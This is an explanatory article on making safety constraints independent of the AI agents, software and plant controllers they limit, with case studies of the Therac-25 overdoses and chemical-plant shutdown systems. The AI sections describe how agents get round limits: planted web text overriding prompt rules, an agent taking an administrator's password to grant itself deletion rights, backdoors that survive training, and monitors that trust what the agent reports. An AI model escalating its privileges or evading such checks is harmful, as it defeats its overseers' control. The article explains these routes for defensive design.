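# Keeping safety constraints independent of the AI components they limit

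## What it means for a constraint to be independent

A safety constraint is a limit on what some part of a system may do, or on the states the system may enter. For example, the pressure in a boiler must stay below a set value, a driverless car must not hit a pedestrian, and a program must not read another user's files. The constrained component is the part whose behaviour is limited, such as a controller, a driving system or a language model. Independence is the degree to which the constraint still works when that component fails, makes a mistake or acts against the constraint. It matters because, when a component enforces its own limit, one fault can both produce a dangerous action and remove the check on it. Nuclear engineers and computer scientists both developed methods for separating constraints from the components they limit in the 1970s, and the problem has returned with AI systems,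 whose behaviour developers cannot fully predict.

### One rule in three places

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its software. An agent here means a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, files and network accounts. This one can access the database of customer orders. Because agents have destroyed live data in practice, the company has a firm rule that the agent must not delete that database. The company can put the rule in at least three places.

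The easiest place to put a constraint is the agent's system prompt, the text that the model receives before the user's request. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), however, the system prompt, the request, tool outputs and file contents all reach the same model, which cannot tell them apart. A web page that the agent opens may therefore contain a sentence that competes with the rule. The rule can also disappear during a long session, because the software around the model condenses earlier text and sometimes drops standing constraints. Even if the rule survives, the model decides what it covers. If the rule forbids deletion, for example, an agent that is rebuilding a table may not count removing the old one as deletion.

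A rule is more secure when it is trained into the model. The developer rewards the model for refusing destructive commands until it refuses them by default, and summarizing a long session cannot remove the rule. But the rule is then part of the same network that produces the commands, so anything that impairs the network's judgement may also impair the rule. Combining several training methods may not help much. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. The three techniques that need few resources to apply (learning from human ratings, from AI ratings, and from a weaker supervisor) shared almost all of these conditions, which Dung and Mai attribute to a common training pipeline. Their analysis is theoretical and, by their own account,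 highly exploratory. They also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which several standard training methods together failed to remove a backdoor, a trained-in habit of misbehaving whenever the prompt contains a certain trigger.

The company's remaining option is to enforce the limit in the database itself. A database server keeps a list of accounts and the operations each may perform. The administrator allows the agent's account to read and edit records but not to delete the database. The server then refuses a deletion command whether the model has misread its task, fallen for a planted sentence or persistently tried to delete the database, because the check does not depend on why the command was sent. *Agenra* (2026), a design for authorising agents' tool calls, has the same goal of blocking forbidden calls "even when the agent deliberately proposes them". This protection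 assumes that the agent cannot edit the list and has no second account with wider rights.

In this example, the agent is the constrained component and the ban on deletion is the constraint. The server's permission check is a monitor, a mechanism that observes the component or its surroundings and checks whether a violation has happened or is about to happen. The enforcement point is where an action can be blocked, replaced or stopped, which here is the step at which the server runs or refuses the command. The safe state is the condition the system enters when the constraint triggers. Here, the request is refused and the database stays intact; in other systems, the power might be off or the brakes on. The monitor and enforcement point are often in the same place, but they can be separate. A program that emails the administrator whenever a table disappears is a monitor without an enforcement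 point, because it detects the deletion only after it has happened and cannot prevent it.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) gives the cycle in symbols. Let s be the state of the environment and t the tool call that the agent proposes. The monitor suspends the call and works out the state to which it would lead,

s′ = Δ(s, t),

where Δ is a function that describes what the tools do. It then applies a policy Π to s′. If Π(s′) = Block, the monitor throws the projected state away and sends the agent a message, so that the agent can try something else. Otherwise the tool runs and s′ becomes the actual state. The scheme is only as good as Δ, since a command whose effects the monitor projects wrongly can pass a perfectly correct policy. Simpler designs avoid the projection. Progent, one of the systems that *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) reviews, compares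 the name and arguments of every tool call with fixed symbolic rules.

### What a constraint can share with its component

A rule outside the model is not independent of it if a single cause can disable both the model and the mechanism that enforces the rule. Reliability engineers call the disabling of several items by one cause a common-cause failure, though Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that the field has no generally accepted definition after almost five decades of analysis. They split the shared cause into a root cause, which is the basic fault, and a coupling factor, which is a shared feature that exposes all the items to that fault. Removing root causes reduces failures of every kind, but independence depends on the coupling factors, which they list as including the same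 design, software, maintenance staff, procedures and physical location. The coupling factors between a constraint and the component it limits can usefully be sorted into five groups: information, platform, origin, authority and specification.

A monitor and the component it limits share *information* when they rely on the same sensors, or when the monitor relies on the component's own reports. If two pressure sensors sit on one tap and solids plug the tap, neither sensor detects a rise in pressure. The same problem arises with AI agents when a second language model approves an agent's actions based on what the agent writes about them. Li and colleagues found a permission monitor like this when they tested coding agents. It received text that the agent controlled.

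*Platform* covers the processor, the power supply and the network. If a controller and its watchdog program run on the same processor, a processor crash stops both. This kind of sharing is at least visible on a wiring diagram.

Two machines in separate buildings can still share an *origin*, meaning their design, training data and developers. Two language models trained on the same text, for example, may both mistake the same disguised command for a harmless one. The usual remedy is diversity, which means building two mechanisms differently so that they are less likely to fail on the same occasion. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, however, some industries avoid diverse equipment because it adds complexity and makes maintenance errors more likely. Experiments are needed to test whether separately built systems do fail on separate occasions.

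*Authority* concerns who can change the constraint or switch it off. An agent that finds an administrator's password can grant its own account the right to delete, so checking its current access is not enough. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates this with a user called O'Hara and a file X. To learn whether O'Hara could ever get at the file, one checks whether he has access now, then whether he can change the list of people with access, then whether he can change the rules about who changes that list, and so on. For the database agent, this chain of permissions has to end at a person or an account that the agent cannot control.

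*Specification* is the idea of what is safe, and the agent and the constraint can both have it wrong. For example, an agent may delete a database labeled "test", as the permission list allows, when that database holds the only copy of the orders. *Agenra* acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from its policy, and that if an attacker corrupts the directory where the monitor looks up addresses, the monitor will follow its rules and still approve the wrong recipient. Separating hardware or accounts does not fix such mistakes, so someone with a different view of the danger has to review the policy.

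Set against these five groups, the places for the database rule compare roughly as follows.

| Shared with the agent | Rule in the instructions | Rule in training | Rule in database permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes | Yes | Little: the server receives the command itself |
| Platform | Yes | Yes | No, if the server is a separate machine |
| Origin | Largely: the model interprets the rule | Yes | No |
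| Authority | Partly: text the agent reads can countermand the rule | Little: the agent cannot ordinarily retrain itself | No, if the agent has no administrator rights |
| Specification | Often | Often | Often |

Training does better than instructions in the authority row, which is easy to overlook if both are grouped as "inside the model". The last row is the same for all three. The engineer who writes the prompt may well also write the permission list, with the same assumptions.

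### The reference monitor

The idea of a check that the checked program cannot tamper with is much older than AI agents. Around 1970, the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents the findings of a panel that examined the obstacle, a malicious user who has legitimate access and writes programs to take over the machine. Designers at the time had assumed a benign environment, so they built their controls to contain accidents.

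The panel recommended a reference monitor. Whenever any program refers to another program, to data or to a device, the monitor compares that reference with a list of authorised types of reference. One can draw the list as a matrix with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object, and entries such as read, write or execute. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the comparing:

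- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the check, the check is worth nothing.
- Every reference must pass through it. If the designers exempt some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

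The report describes a commercial mainframe, the HIS 635, that fell short. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the supervisor of the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement suspended, so some memory references went unchecked. The supervisor was also too large to be verified as a checking mechanism itself. With its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far more than anyone could analyse completely. Nor was the system safe from tampering, since several teams had already broken into it. Anderson doubted that repairs would help, and thought a system had little chance of becoming secure unless its designers had planned for security from the beginning.

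Li and colleagues apply the same requirements to rules in an agent's prompt and conclude that such rules meet none of them. Other text can override the rule, nothing forces the model to consult it before each action, and the mechanism that interprets it is the entire language model, which is far too large for the kind of analysis Anderson had in mind. A second language model used as a monitor can resist tampering better and check the agent's actions more reliably, provided that its designers keep it out of the agent's reach, but it is also too large to analyze in this way. Li and colleagues trace the gap to the assumption in agent products that the model is a cooperative component, much as mainframe designers once assumed their users were, whereas operating systems treat a running program as possibly hostile.

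Saltzer and Schroeder turned this line of work into a set of design principles. One of the two that matter most here is complete mediation, which requires checking authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They are wary of reusing the stored result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. In the database example, a ban on the delete command doesn't cover the routine that restores an old backup over the live data. Li and colleagues found a similar gap in coding agents, where access checks were inside individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused could still be made from the command line.

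Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to open a lock. If different people, organisations or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder give bank deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as examples. The company could let the agent request a deletion and have the server wait for confirmation from an employee's account. This fails if the agent can read the employee's password.

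Under a related principle, fail-safe defaults, a system should list what it permits and refuse everything else. A mistake in such a list tends to block something legitimate, and a user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly without anyone noticing.

Security and reliability engineering leave out different causes of failure. Anderson's model assumes that the hardware works and that the system has correctly identified its users. Rausand and Lundteigen's list of root causes includes errors of specification, installation and maintenance, and stress beyond design limits, but not attacks. An AI agent can go wrong by accident or because somebody has manipulated it, so a constraint on one probably needs both kinds of analysis.

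### The arithmetic of shared failure

Let p be the probability that the component fails dangerously on some occasion, and q the probability that the monitor fails when needed. If the two failures are independent, both happen with probability pq. This is the reason to add a second mechanism, since two fairly unreliable parts can be reliable in combination.

In general, though, the joint probability is p multiplied by the probability that the monitor fails *given that the component has failed*. Suppose that a share β of component failures also disables the monitor, and that in the remaining share, 1 − β, the monitor fails only at its own rate q. Then

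P(both fail) = p[β + (1 − β)q] = βp + (1 − β)pq.

The joint probability is the product pq again when β = 0, and it rises to p when β = 1, where the monitor adds no protection. For values in between, the term βp does not depend on q, so the joint probability cannot fall below βp however good the monitor becomes. The two terms are equal when β = q/(1 + q), or approximately q when q is small. Once the monitor's own failures are rarer than the shared ones, improving the monitor further reduces the joint probability only slightly, and it is more useful to work on whatever the monitor has in common with the component.

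The formula adapts the β-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 for redundant channels of identical design. There β is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a common cause. For two such channels, either of which can do the job, with a rate λ of undetected dangerous failures and a test at every interval τ, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability of failure on demand as

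PFD ≈ [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2.

When failures are rare, the common-cause term is larger than the first term unless β is tiny, because it contains λτ while the first contains the square of λτ. Adding a third channel and requiring any two of the three changes the first term but not the second, because the model assumes that a common cause disables every channel. Dung and Mai likewise argue that ten AI safety techniques that all fail under the same conditions protect no better than one. Industrial standards use probabilities of this kind to sort safety functions into safety integrity levels.

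Values of β come from expert judgement, checklists or operating records. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety, has 37 questions and gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores look somewhat arbitrary. These values apply to industrial hardware, and there is no reason to expect them to hold for a language model and its monitor.

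The formula treats β as a fixed property of the design, so a value estimated from accidents may be much too low when failures are deliberate. An attacker searches for cases where the component and monitor fail together, and can repeat any that turn up. An agent working against its own limits could do the same.

### Limits of the principle

Nobody can bring β to zero. A monitor has to observe the component or its surroundings and be able to act on them, and one fault can reach both the monitor and the component through either connection. Dung and Mai cite an argument by Cappelen and colleagues (2025) that every safety technique depends on fallible bottlenecks, such as the people who write the code and the devices that run it. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. To them, a violation is a sign of possible trouble, and the designer should check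 whether it matters in the case at hand.

A separate mechanism can also cause harm. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) gives the example of automatic emergency braking, which overrides the driver to prevent a collision. Braking hard when the road is clear may cause severe harm, so the safety function needs a safety argument too. A block, stop or takeover when nothing was wrong is a false intervention. The joint probability above counts only missed dangers, not false interventions, so a monitor that refused everything would have a q of zero.

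For agents, the trade-off is hard to avoid. Whether an action is authorised often depends on where a piece of information came from and what the user intended. *Kairos* (2026), a security design for agents, points out that a monitor can only approximate where information came from and cannot specify the user's intent in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block actions must therefore err towards refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through. *Kairos* reduces this problem by holding some effects in a staging area and validating them before they become final. This works for changes to files or databases, but not for messages to outside parties, which cannot be recalled once sent.

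Independence also does not replace a well-behaved component. The probability p multiplies every term of the formula, so halving it halves the joint probability whatever the values of β and q. And a constraint covers only what is written into it. The agent in the example has no permission to delete the database, but it can edit records, so it could overwrite every order with a blank. Only its training and instructions prevent that. Rueß and Burton see a similar limit for machines that switch from an AI controller to a conventional safe channel when a monitor detects trouble. In their view, such engineering decisions make only a rather small class of systems manageable, mostly automated functions with some machine learning added. Good behaviour also reduces the monitor's overhead. According to *Kairos*, validating effects just before they become final adds less overhead than blocking each proposal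 when violations are rare, and they are rare only if the agent mostly does what its user intends.

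## Therac-25: a radiation machine without hardware interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by the government-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died of the effects. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, which keep the beam off when the machine is in an unsafe configuration, whatever the computer does. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied instead on the software that also ran the machine. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, letters and government files, but had to infer much of what they report about how AECL developed and tested its software.

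### Two beams and a turntable

A medical linear accelerator produces a beam of electrons. To treat shallow tissue, the Therac-25 used the electrons directly, at energies from 5 to 25 million electron volts (MeV). To reach deeper tissue, it fired 25 MeV electrons at a target, which gave off X-rays. A rotating turntable carried the equipment for each mode into the path of the beam. The electron position had magnets that spread the beam, because the raw beam is concentrated enough to be dangerous. The X-ray position had the target and a cone-shaped flattener that made the X-rays uniform across the treatment area. In a third position, called field light, the beam was supposed to stay off while a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where it would land.

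The flattener absorbs so much radiation that X-ray mode needs about 100 times the electron current of electron mode to give a comparable dose. If the machine fires at that current with the target and flattener out of the way, a narrow beam of electrons hits the patient at many times the intended strength. The safety constraint is that the beam must not run at X-ray current unless the target and flattener are in place.

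On the Therac-20, this constraint did not depend on the computer. AECL and a French company, CGR, had based the machine on an older one that hospitals had used without a computer, and the computer only added convenience. Independent circuits monitored electron-beam scanning, and mechanical interlocks guarded the rest of the machine. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. A minicomputer moved the turntable, read its position from three microswitches and controlled whether the beam could start. The machine still had an interlock system that cut the power after certain hardware faults, but no separate device checked that the turntable was in the right position for the beam.

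The constraint therefore ran on the same processor and in the same program as the component it limited, and one programmer had written both. Leveson and Turner saw companies in other industries make the same choice because they thought hardware backups were not worth the expense or trusted software more. Uber later made a comparable decision when it switched off the factory-fitted emergency braking in a self-driving test car.

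### The six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it, though people can survive higher doses to a small area. The doses below are estimates. When clinics later reproduced the faults, the dose varied enormously from one machine to another.

| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome | Software fault |
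|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of a shoulder and arm | Unknown |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of her cancer in November; would have needed a hip replacement because of the overdose | Unknown, possibly the counter |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | No figure; probably much lower than in 1987 | Skin ulcer and dead tissue, repaired by surgery; minor disability | Unknown |
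| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications after five months | Data-entry race |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | Brain injury; died after three weeks | Data-entry race |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications; already had terminal cancer | Counter |

Operators could not act as a second check, because they relied on the machine's own readings. During the March accident in Tyler, the console showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units where the operator had requested 202. The ion chambers, which measure the beam, had saturated and were reading low. The machine had classed the problem as a pause, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up to find help. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the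 intercom was broken. Leveson and Turner report that she learned something was wrong when he pounded on the treatment room door.

### How the software failed

The Tyler accidents came from a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the order in which parts of a program happen to run. The program stored the chosen mode and energy in two bytes. One routine used the first byte to position the turntable, and another used the second to set the beam. The sequence was:

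1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen, which the program recorded as the end of data entry.
2. The data-entry routine set the beam for X-rays and began to adjust the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
3. A subroutine was meant to look for corrections during this delay. It looked only while a certain flag was set, and it cleared that flag itself at the end of its first run. Since it ran several times, once for each magnet, it missed any later correction.
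4. Within the 8 seconds, the operator changed "x" to "e" for electron and returned to the bottom of the screen. The turntable moved to the electron position.
5. The data-entry routine finished without reading the mode again. The beam was still set for X-rays, and nothing in the program compared its settings with the turntable.

The screen showed the corrected prescription throughout. The error appeared only when someone typed quickly, so experienced operators were the most likely to cause it. After the first accident, AECL's engineers tested the Tyler machine for a day without reproducing it. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the error message whenever they wanted. AECL reproduced the fault only after he explained how fast the operator had to type.

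The second Yakima accident involved a different error. While the machine was being set up, a routine ran several hundred times, and each time it added one to a variable called Class3. Any value other than zero meant that another routine should check the turntable. But Class3 was a single byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so each pass computed

Class3 ← (Class3 + 1) mod 256.

On every 256th pass, Class3 was zero and the program skipped the check. The operator had put the turntable in the field-light position to line up the patient, and then gave the "set" command just as Class3 was zero. The program found no recorded fault and turned on the full 25 MeV beam, with no target in place and no magnets spreading it. AECL repaired the program by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value instead of counting.

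Leveson and Turner describe this error, too, as a type of race condition. A 2013 NYU course handout disputes that, reducing the code to a single thread, in which nothing runs concurrently, and finding that the error remains. The distinction matters for testing because better coordination between the routines would have fixed the Tyler fault but not this one.

### The same error on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, checked whether his Therac-20 had the same fault. He had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using the machine, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem stopped for months. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain editing sequences blew the fuses, and he traced the problem to the error that had caused the Tyler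 overdoses. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

The same programming error existed in the Therac-20, which had independent protection, and the Therac-25, which did not, but it killed patients only on the Therac-25. This comes close to a natural experiment, and the difference is hard to credit to better programming on the Therac-20.

The comparison has weaknesses. The machines differed in other ways, including a new accelerator design and a higher maximum energy on the Therac-25. Their programs overlapped but were not identical, and the evidence of a shared error concerns the data-entry race, not the counter. It is also unknown how many of the blown fuses in Chicago prevented an overdose, since the machine was used for teaching and a student may have been practising with nobody on the table. A proper comparison would also need the number of treatments on each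 model. Although no Therac-20 injuries were reported, some may have occurred, since a study by the congressional auditor found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

The blown fuses also show that a good safeguard can hide the error it protects against. They had been a nuisance in Chicago ever since the centre acquired its Therac-20, but no one connected them with a dangerous error until people had died elsewhere. The Therac-20's safety record could not show how the same routines would behave without its protective circuits. AECL reused some of these routines in the Therac-25, including the error, without the hardware that had contained it.

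### Software in the safety analysis

In March 1983, AECL analysed the Therac-25 with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the failures that could cause it. AECL left out any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them, and considered only computer failures caused by faulty parts or random disturbances, such as alpha particles. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, but did not justify either number.

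According to Leveson (1995), in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, the Therac-25's software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL mistook this reliability for safety. The low failure rate was nearly all that protected patients, because the machine had little else to prevent an overdose when the software failed.

AECL produced another doubtful number after the Hamilton accident. Its engineers suspected a microswitch on the turntable, although they could not reproduce the failure. They redesigned the switch logic and claimed to have improved the hazard rate by at least five orders of magnitude. Leveson suggests they may have multiplied the switch's failure probability, typically 10⁻⁵, by those of the other interlocks. That calculation would assume the failures were independent and the switch had been the cause. The new switches still sent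 their signals to the same computer. The hospital physicist at Yakima later wrote that AECL's claim was one reason the staff had not believed their first patient was overdosed.

A later analysis, which the FDA required, was more cautious. It treated any combination of software faults as one event, and if software started a hazard, the analysis did not rely on other software to contain it. This is a crude way to allow for common-cause failure, but Leveson and Turner thought it reasonable. They objected to AECL's use of a single failure rate for every kind of software error, which they compared to using one rate for every way a car can fail.

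### Putting the hardware back

People outside AECL asked for an independent check long before the company added one. In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a potentiometer, an electrical position sensor, to verify the turntable's position separately from the computer. Canada's radiation protection bureau asked for an independent interlock in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986. AECL did not install one at the time, and four of the six overdoses came after the consultant's report.

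The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986, and AECL at first proposed mostly software changes, along with one new shutdown circuit. After the second Yakima accident, the FDA concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation. In February 1987, the American and Canadian authorities had AECL tell its customers to stop routine treatment, and this lasted until August. The final plan of July 1987 included these hardware changes:

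- A circuit that shuts off the beam after one pulse of excessive radiation. The old arrangement needed three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds.
- A potentiometer that shows operators the exact position of the turntable.
- Interlocks that prevent the beam from starting in the field-light position or between positions, and that require the target and flattener to be in place for X-rays.

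The later safety analysis called for ten more hardware changes, including interlocks to back up the software's control of electron scanning and energy selection. An outside consultant had inspected that code and found no faulty paths, but the code was too complex for the inspection to give much confidence. AECL thus retrofitted the kind of protection that the Therac-20 had from the beginning.

### What an interlock would have prevented

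An independent interlock could have prevented the last three overdoses if it had checked the beam itself, or whether the beam's settings matched the turntable. The clinic in Vancouver had added roughly this kind of interlock, which measured the current from the electron gun, and AECL called it redundant. A device that only compared the turntable with the requested mode would probably have let the beam start at Tyler, where the turntable was in the electron position, as the prescription on the screen required.

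At Yakima in 1987, by contrast, a position check would have been enough. It is less certain that the single-pulse circuit would have worked there, because it relied on the ion chambers, and the field-light position had none. An AECL manager said that the changes already planned after Tyler would have prevented the accident, but the FDA still required a turntable interlock. Some users also wanted a fixed ion chamber to measure the beam wherever the turntable was. An interlock would probably have prevented the first three overdoses too, but this is uncertain because nobody knows the exact fault.

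None of these devices would have caught some other problems, which need not involve a dangerous pulse or a misplaced turntable. Users complained that poor design gave patients 10 to 30% too little radiation. If an operator entered a very low dose, the program could silently substitute another value. The interlocks could also be wrong. The FDA found that AECL's description of the new turntable circuit had the "high" and "low" signals reversed.

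Leveson and Turner give equal weight to causes that a hardware interlock would not have fixed. AECL had no proper procedure for following up accident reports. In June 1985 the physicist in Marietta asked whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers told him this was impossible. By his account, the physicist at Tyler heard from AECL nine months later that there had been no overdoses, although the company already knew of the Hamilton accident. A serious investigation of the first reports might have spared later patients even without an interlock, if only because hospitals would have stopped using the machine. Better software practice would also have helped, since AECL did little testing of individual parts of the program and documented it poorly.

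These other failures explain why the errors existed and why the accidents continued for so long, but a typing correction could be fatal because the machine lacked hardware interlocks. In *The Therac-25*, a reassessment thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) found that designers of medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants were still often replacing hardware backups with software, or putting software in charge of the backups that remained. She also warned against assuming that coding errors are the usual danger, because in her view nearly all accidents involving software come from mistaken requirements, which an interlock may share.

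## Chemical plants and reactors: separate shutdown systems

A chemical plant usually has two automatic systems on the same equipment. The basic process control system runs the plant by reading temperatures, pressures and flows and continually adjusting valves and heaters. The safety instrumented system, or shutdown system, shuts the equipment down if a reading passes a fixed limit and otherwise does nothing. It has its own sensors, valves and logic solver, the computer or relay circuit that triggers the shutdown. AECL decided against this kind of duplication on the Therac-25, but the process industry has written it into international standards.

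In a vessel where a chemical reaction produces gas, the controller keeps the pressure steady by adjusting the valve that lets in raw material. If it opens that valve too far, the pressure rises and the vessel may burst. The shutdown system measures the pressure with a second sensor and closes a second valve on the feed line when the pressure reaches the limit. If the pressure continues to rise, a mechanical relief valve opens and lets the gas out. The controller is the constrained component, the pressure limit is the constraint, and the safe state is a vessel with no feed.

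### Why plants separate control from shutdown

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), industry guidance for companies that buy and run such systems, lists five reasons for the separation. The most obvious is that a fault in the control system is less likely to disable the shutdown system as well. Engineers also change the control system far more often than the shutdown system, and separation lets them do so freely. They can test and assess a separate shutdown system more easily, protect it better from intruders, and show with less analysis that its design is sound. Separation requires extra hardware, but it saves engineering work over the plant's lifetime.

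Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) govern the arrangement. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants such as refineries. Under both, designers must either make the control system meet the safety standard, with the analysis and testing this involves, or make it independent enough that it cannot compromise the shutdown system. Most plants choose independence, since few would want to apply safety procedures to every change in a control program.

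IEC (2003), the first edition of the main part of IEC 61511, since replaced by a second, explains what adequate independence means when one system performs both safety and ordinary functions. Neither a failure of the ordinary functions nor programming access to them must be able to cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. An engineer's permission to edit the control program, for example, should not also let them alter the shutdown program.

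The standard allows some sharing between the two systems. They may exchange operating data, and designers often want them to share sensors and valves, which are expensive to install and maintain. But if the failure of a shared device would upset the control system and require the shutdown system to act, the designer must show by analysis that the overall risk is acceptable before sharing it, because the same fault could also disable the shutdown system.

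IEC also sets requirements for what happens around a shutdown:

- Operators need a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that works without the logic solver.
- After a shutdown, the equipment normally stays in the safe state until someone resets the system.
- Parts that do not fail safely when they lose power need a backup supply and a means of detecting the loss.
- The designer must specify how staff may bypass the system, for example to test it, and how the bypass ends.

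The specification for a shutdown system must set a maximum rate of false interventions. It must also identify safe states that become dangerous in combination. For instance, one vessel can safely release gas to the flare, the stack where a plant burns off waste gas, but several vessels doing so at once may overload it.

### Safety integrity levels

The standards define four safety integrity levels for how dependable a safety function must be. The level depends on the average probability of failure when the function is needed, or on the rate of dangerous failures if the function works continuously.

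| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, in continuous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the probability of failure on demand. A level applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve, so a good logic solver cannot make up for a valve that sticks. IEC calls for avoiding level 4 wherever practicable, because that performance is hard to maintain over the life of the equipment. If an analysis results in level 4, the engineers should consider making the process itself safer or adding another layer of protection.

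Two functions of lower levels can together satisfy a higher one, such as a level 2 and a level 1 function where the plant needs level 3. Carmakers split demanding requirements in a similar way. The combination works only if the two functions rarely fail together. The calculated levels also account poorly for design mistakes, because engineers can assess many causes of systematic failure only qualitatively, as IEC acknowledges. A shutdown system with the wrong pressure limit in its program will fail every time, whatever its calculated level.

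An ordinary control system can contribute to safety, for example by sounding an alarm. But unless it meets the safety standard, a plant may only claim a risk reduction factor of less than 10 for it, which is worse than level 1. IEC points out that part of the control system may itself start the accident. The current IEC edition still has a clause on the control system as a protection layer. According to Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, this clause keeps the ceiling at 10 and allows at most two items from the control system in any one accident scenario. Kenexis also warns in a podcast on the subject that a spare controller on hot standby does not count as redundancy. The spare protects against a broken processor, but if it runs the same program, it will make the same mistakes.

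### A layers-of-protection example

Engineers often decide which level a shutdown system needs by layers-of-protection analysis. They estimate how often something starts a particular accident, then multiply by the probability that each protective layer fails. Suppose that the vessel's controller fails dangerously 0.2 times a year, or once in five years, and the relief valve fails on 1 demand in 100. Without a shutdown system, the vessel would burst

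0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 times a year,

or once in 500 years. The company's target is at most one accident in 100,000 years, which is 0.00001 a year. If q is the probability that the shutdown system fails on demand, then

0.002 × q ≤ 0.00001, so q ≤ 0.005.

This falls within level 2, but meeting level 2 is not enough, since a system that fails on 0.009 of demands also belongs to that level and would miss the target. The parts of the chain share the allowance of 0.005. If the sensor fails on 0.001 of demands, the logic solver on 0.0001 and the valve on 0.003, the total is about 0.0041, which is acceptable, and most of it comes from the valve.

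Now suppose that the company saves money by letting the controller and the shutdown system use one pressure sensor. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller lets in more material to raise the pressure, and the shutdown system sees no reason to act. Say that 5% of dangerous controller failures happen in this way. The frequency of accidents through this path alone is

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

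or one in 10,000 years, ten times the target. This is the βp term of the shared-failure formula, so a better logic solver or shutdown valve would not help. Adding the remaining 95% of controller failures, with q at 0.005, raises the total only to about 0.00011.

To meet the target, the company has to reduce what the controller and shutdown system share, most obviously by adding a second sensor on its own tap. If only 0.25% of controller failures disabled the shutdown system, the shared path would use up half the target, leaving room for the shutdown system to fail on about 0.25% of the remaining demands.

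The analysis also assumes that the relief valve is independent. One item on IEC's checklist for common causes is whether the same thing could plug both the relief valves and the sensors. If so, the 1 in 100 failure estimate for the relief valve is also too low when the sensors are plugged.

The limit on credit for the control system matters for the same reason. Suppose an engineer counts a high-pressure alarm in the control system as another layer and claims nearly the full factor of 10. The shutdown system would then be allowed to fail on almost 5% of demands, so level 1 would be enough. But the accident begins when the controller fails, and if the same controller runs the alarm, the alarm may not sound.

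### Shared networks and workstations

Many plants have brought their control and shutdown systems closer together. The 61508 Association describes a range of designs. In older, "air-gapped" plants, the two systems have separate networks, workstations and logic solvers, often from different suppliers. Some plants add a simple data link between the logic solvers. In "integrated" designs, the systems keep their own logic solvers but communicate over a common network, and engineers may program both from one workstation. "Common" designs run control and shutdown functions in the same logic solver, sometimes on the same processor. In 2017, integrated designs were spreading, but there were still few common designs.

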